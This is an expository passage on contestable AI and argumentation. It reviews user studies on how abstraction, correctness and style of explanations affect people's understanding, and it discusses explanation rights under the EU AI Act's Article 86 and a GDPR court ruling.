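Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a different decision, whereas contesting a decision means claiming that it was wrong. In *Contestable AI Needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante and colleagues (2024) argue that a contestable system must be able to explain itself step by step and assess the objections it receives, and must also revise how it decides when an objection succeeds. They say most AI systems lack both abilities, and they consider argumentation ideally suited to providing them because an objection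 can be treated as another argument in the argument graph.

Some other uses of "contestable" set a lower standard. In *Clash of the Explainers*, Methnani, Dignum and Theodorou (2023) call a system contestable if it provides information on why a decision was the best one possible, so a bank's system could qualify even if the bank never changed a decision.

Argumentation makes the effect of an objection predictable, as the film example shows. The film recommender can accept every correction because users are the authority on their own taste, but a bank has to check an applicant's claim that their income is higher than the bank thinks. The framework only calculates what follows if the claim is true. The case for argumentation is therefore strongest where objections are easy to verify, such as an objection to a wrong entry in a credit record, and weaker where the dispute is about how much an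 income should count.

### Whether logical explanations help people

Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested on 99 people whether removing or grouping details makes an explanation more useful. Participants saw two explained examples of, say, a slow-growing cactus, then classified six new ones without explanations. They did the same for flowers and mushrooms. The explanations came from a logic program in four versions:

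- the full chain of reasoning;
- a version without details that made no difference among the examples in the experiment;
- a version that grouped details with the same effect, such as "water or mud";
- a version with both changes.

Grouping details significantly improved accuracy, whether or not some details were also removed. Removal alone did not, but only 15 people saw that version, so the sample could have been too small to detect a moderate benefit. Participants who saw both changes answered significantly faster than those who saw the full chain. Saribatur and colleagues attribute the speed to removing details, but all the significant differences in speed involve the version that combined both changes. None of the changes significantly affected confidence.

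This is weak evidence against treating minimality as a goal in itself. Grouping did improve accuracy, but it requires new terms that an abductive explanation does not provide.

Another experiment bears on whether exactness is worth the effort. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people graphs of data over time. Highlighting marked the part that a simulated AI had supposedly used to sort each graph into one of two classes. The highlighting overlapped with the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision in 20 more rounds.

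Participants did worse when 70% or 55% of the explanations were correct than when all were, with no further drop between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' own ratings tracked their performance only when the explanations were fully correct.

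The experiment suggests that a more faithful explanation will not automatically give people a better understanding of the model. However, it used highlighted regions rather than logical explanations, and it tested how well people predict typical cases, while a proof is most useful when someone needs to rule out an exception.

*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared rules, feature-importance scores and counterfactuals as explanations for predictions about business processes. Participants found rules the most satisfying and the easiest to understand, but no style had a significant effect on their confidence in their decisions. They found counterfactuals less satisfying, although the study suggests they may improve performance.

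Explanations can also make people rely on a system when it is wrong. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites a 2023 stock-trading experiment by Cau and colleagues. People followed confident but mistaken AI advice more often when it was explained with similar examples than when it was explained with rules or features. This favors rules over examples, but it does not show that rules are better than no explanation.

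Formal logic can itself be hard for people to interpret. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic (for System Validation)*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods, to judge formal specifications for an agent playing capture the flag in a grid. Participants had to decide whether each specification would keep the agent safe and let it complete its task, and on average they were right only 45% of the time. They tended to approve specifications, so they did better on valid ones than on invalid ones. Many were overconfident, especially those who knew formal methods.

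Checking a specification is harder than reading the reason for one decision, because the reader must work out the specification's consequences in many situations. But people who use extracted rules to judge a whole model face a similar task, and this experiment gives little reason to expect that they will notice a bad rule.

### The right to an explanation in the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in certain decisions, and of the main elements of those decisions. The organization that uses the system, such as a bank, must provide the explanation. The right applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

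The right in Article 86 covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not recommending films. Many systems that recommend treatments count as high-risk under the rules for medical devices instead, so the right does not cover them.

The article applies from August 2, 2026, under the Act's original timetable. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, including the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Any postponement could therefore affect a refused applicant's right under the article.

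The article does not require a proof, a minimal set of features or a counterfactual. An abductive explanation could help a bank state the main elements of a decision, but so could a SHAP score, if a court found it clear and meaningful. The bank must also explain the system's role in the procedure, which no analysis of the model can show because it depends on what the bank's staff did with the output. The article also gives no right to a different decision.

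An older right, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, comes closer to what contrastive explanations offer. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation, but suggested that telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company can confirm such a statement by running its model once on the altered data, without a solver.
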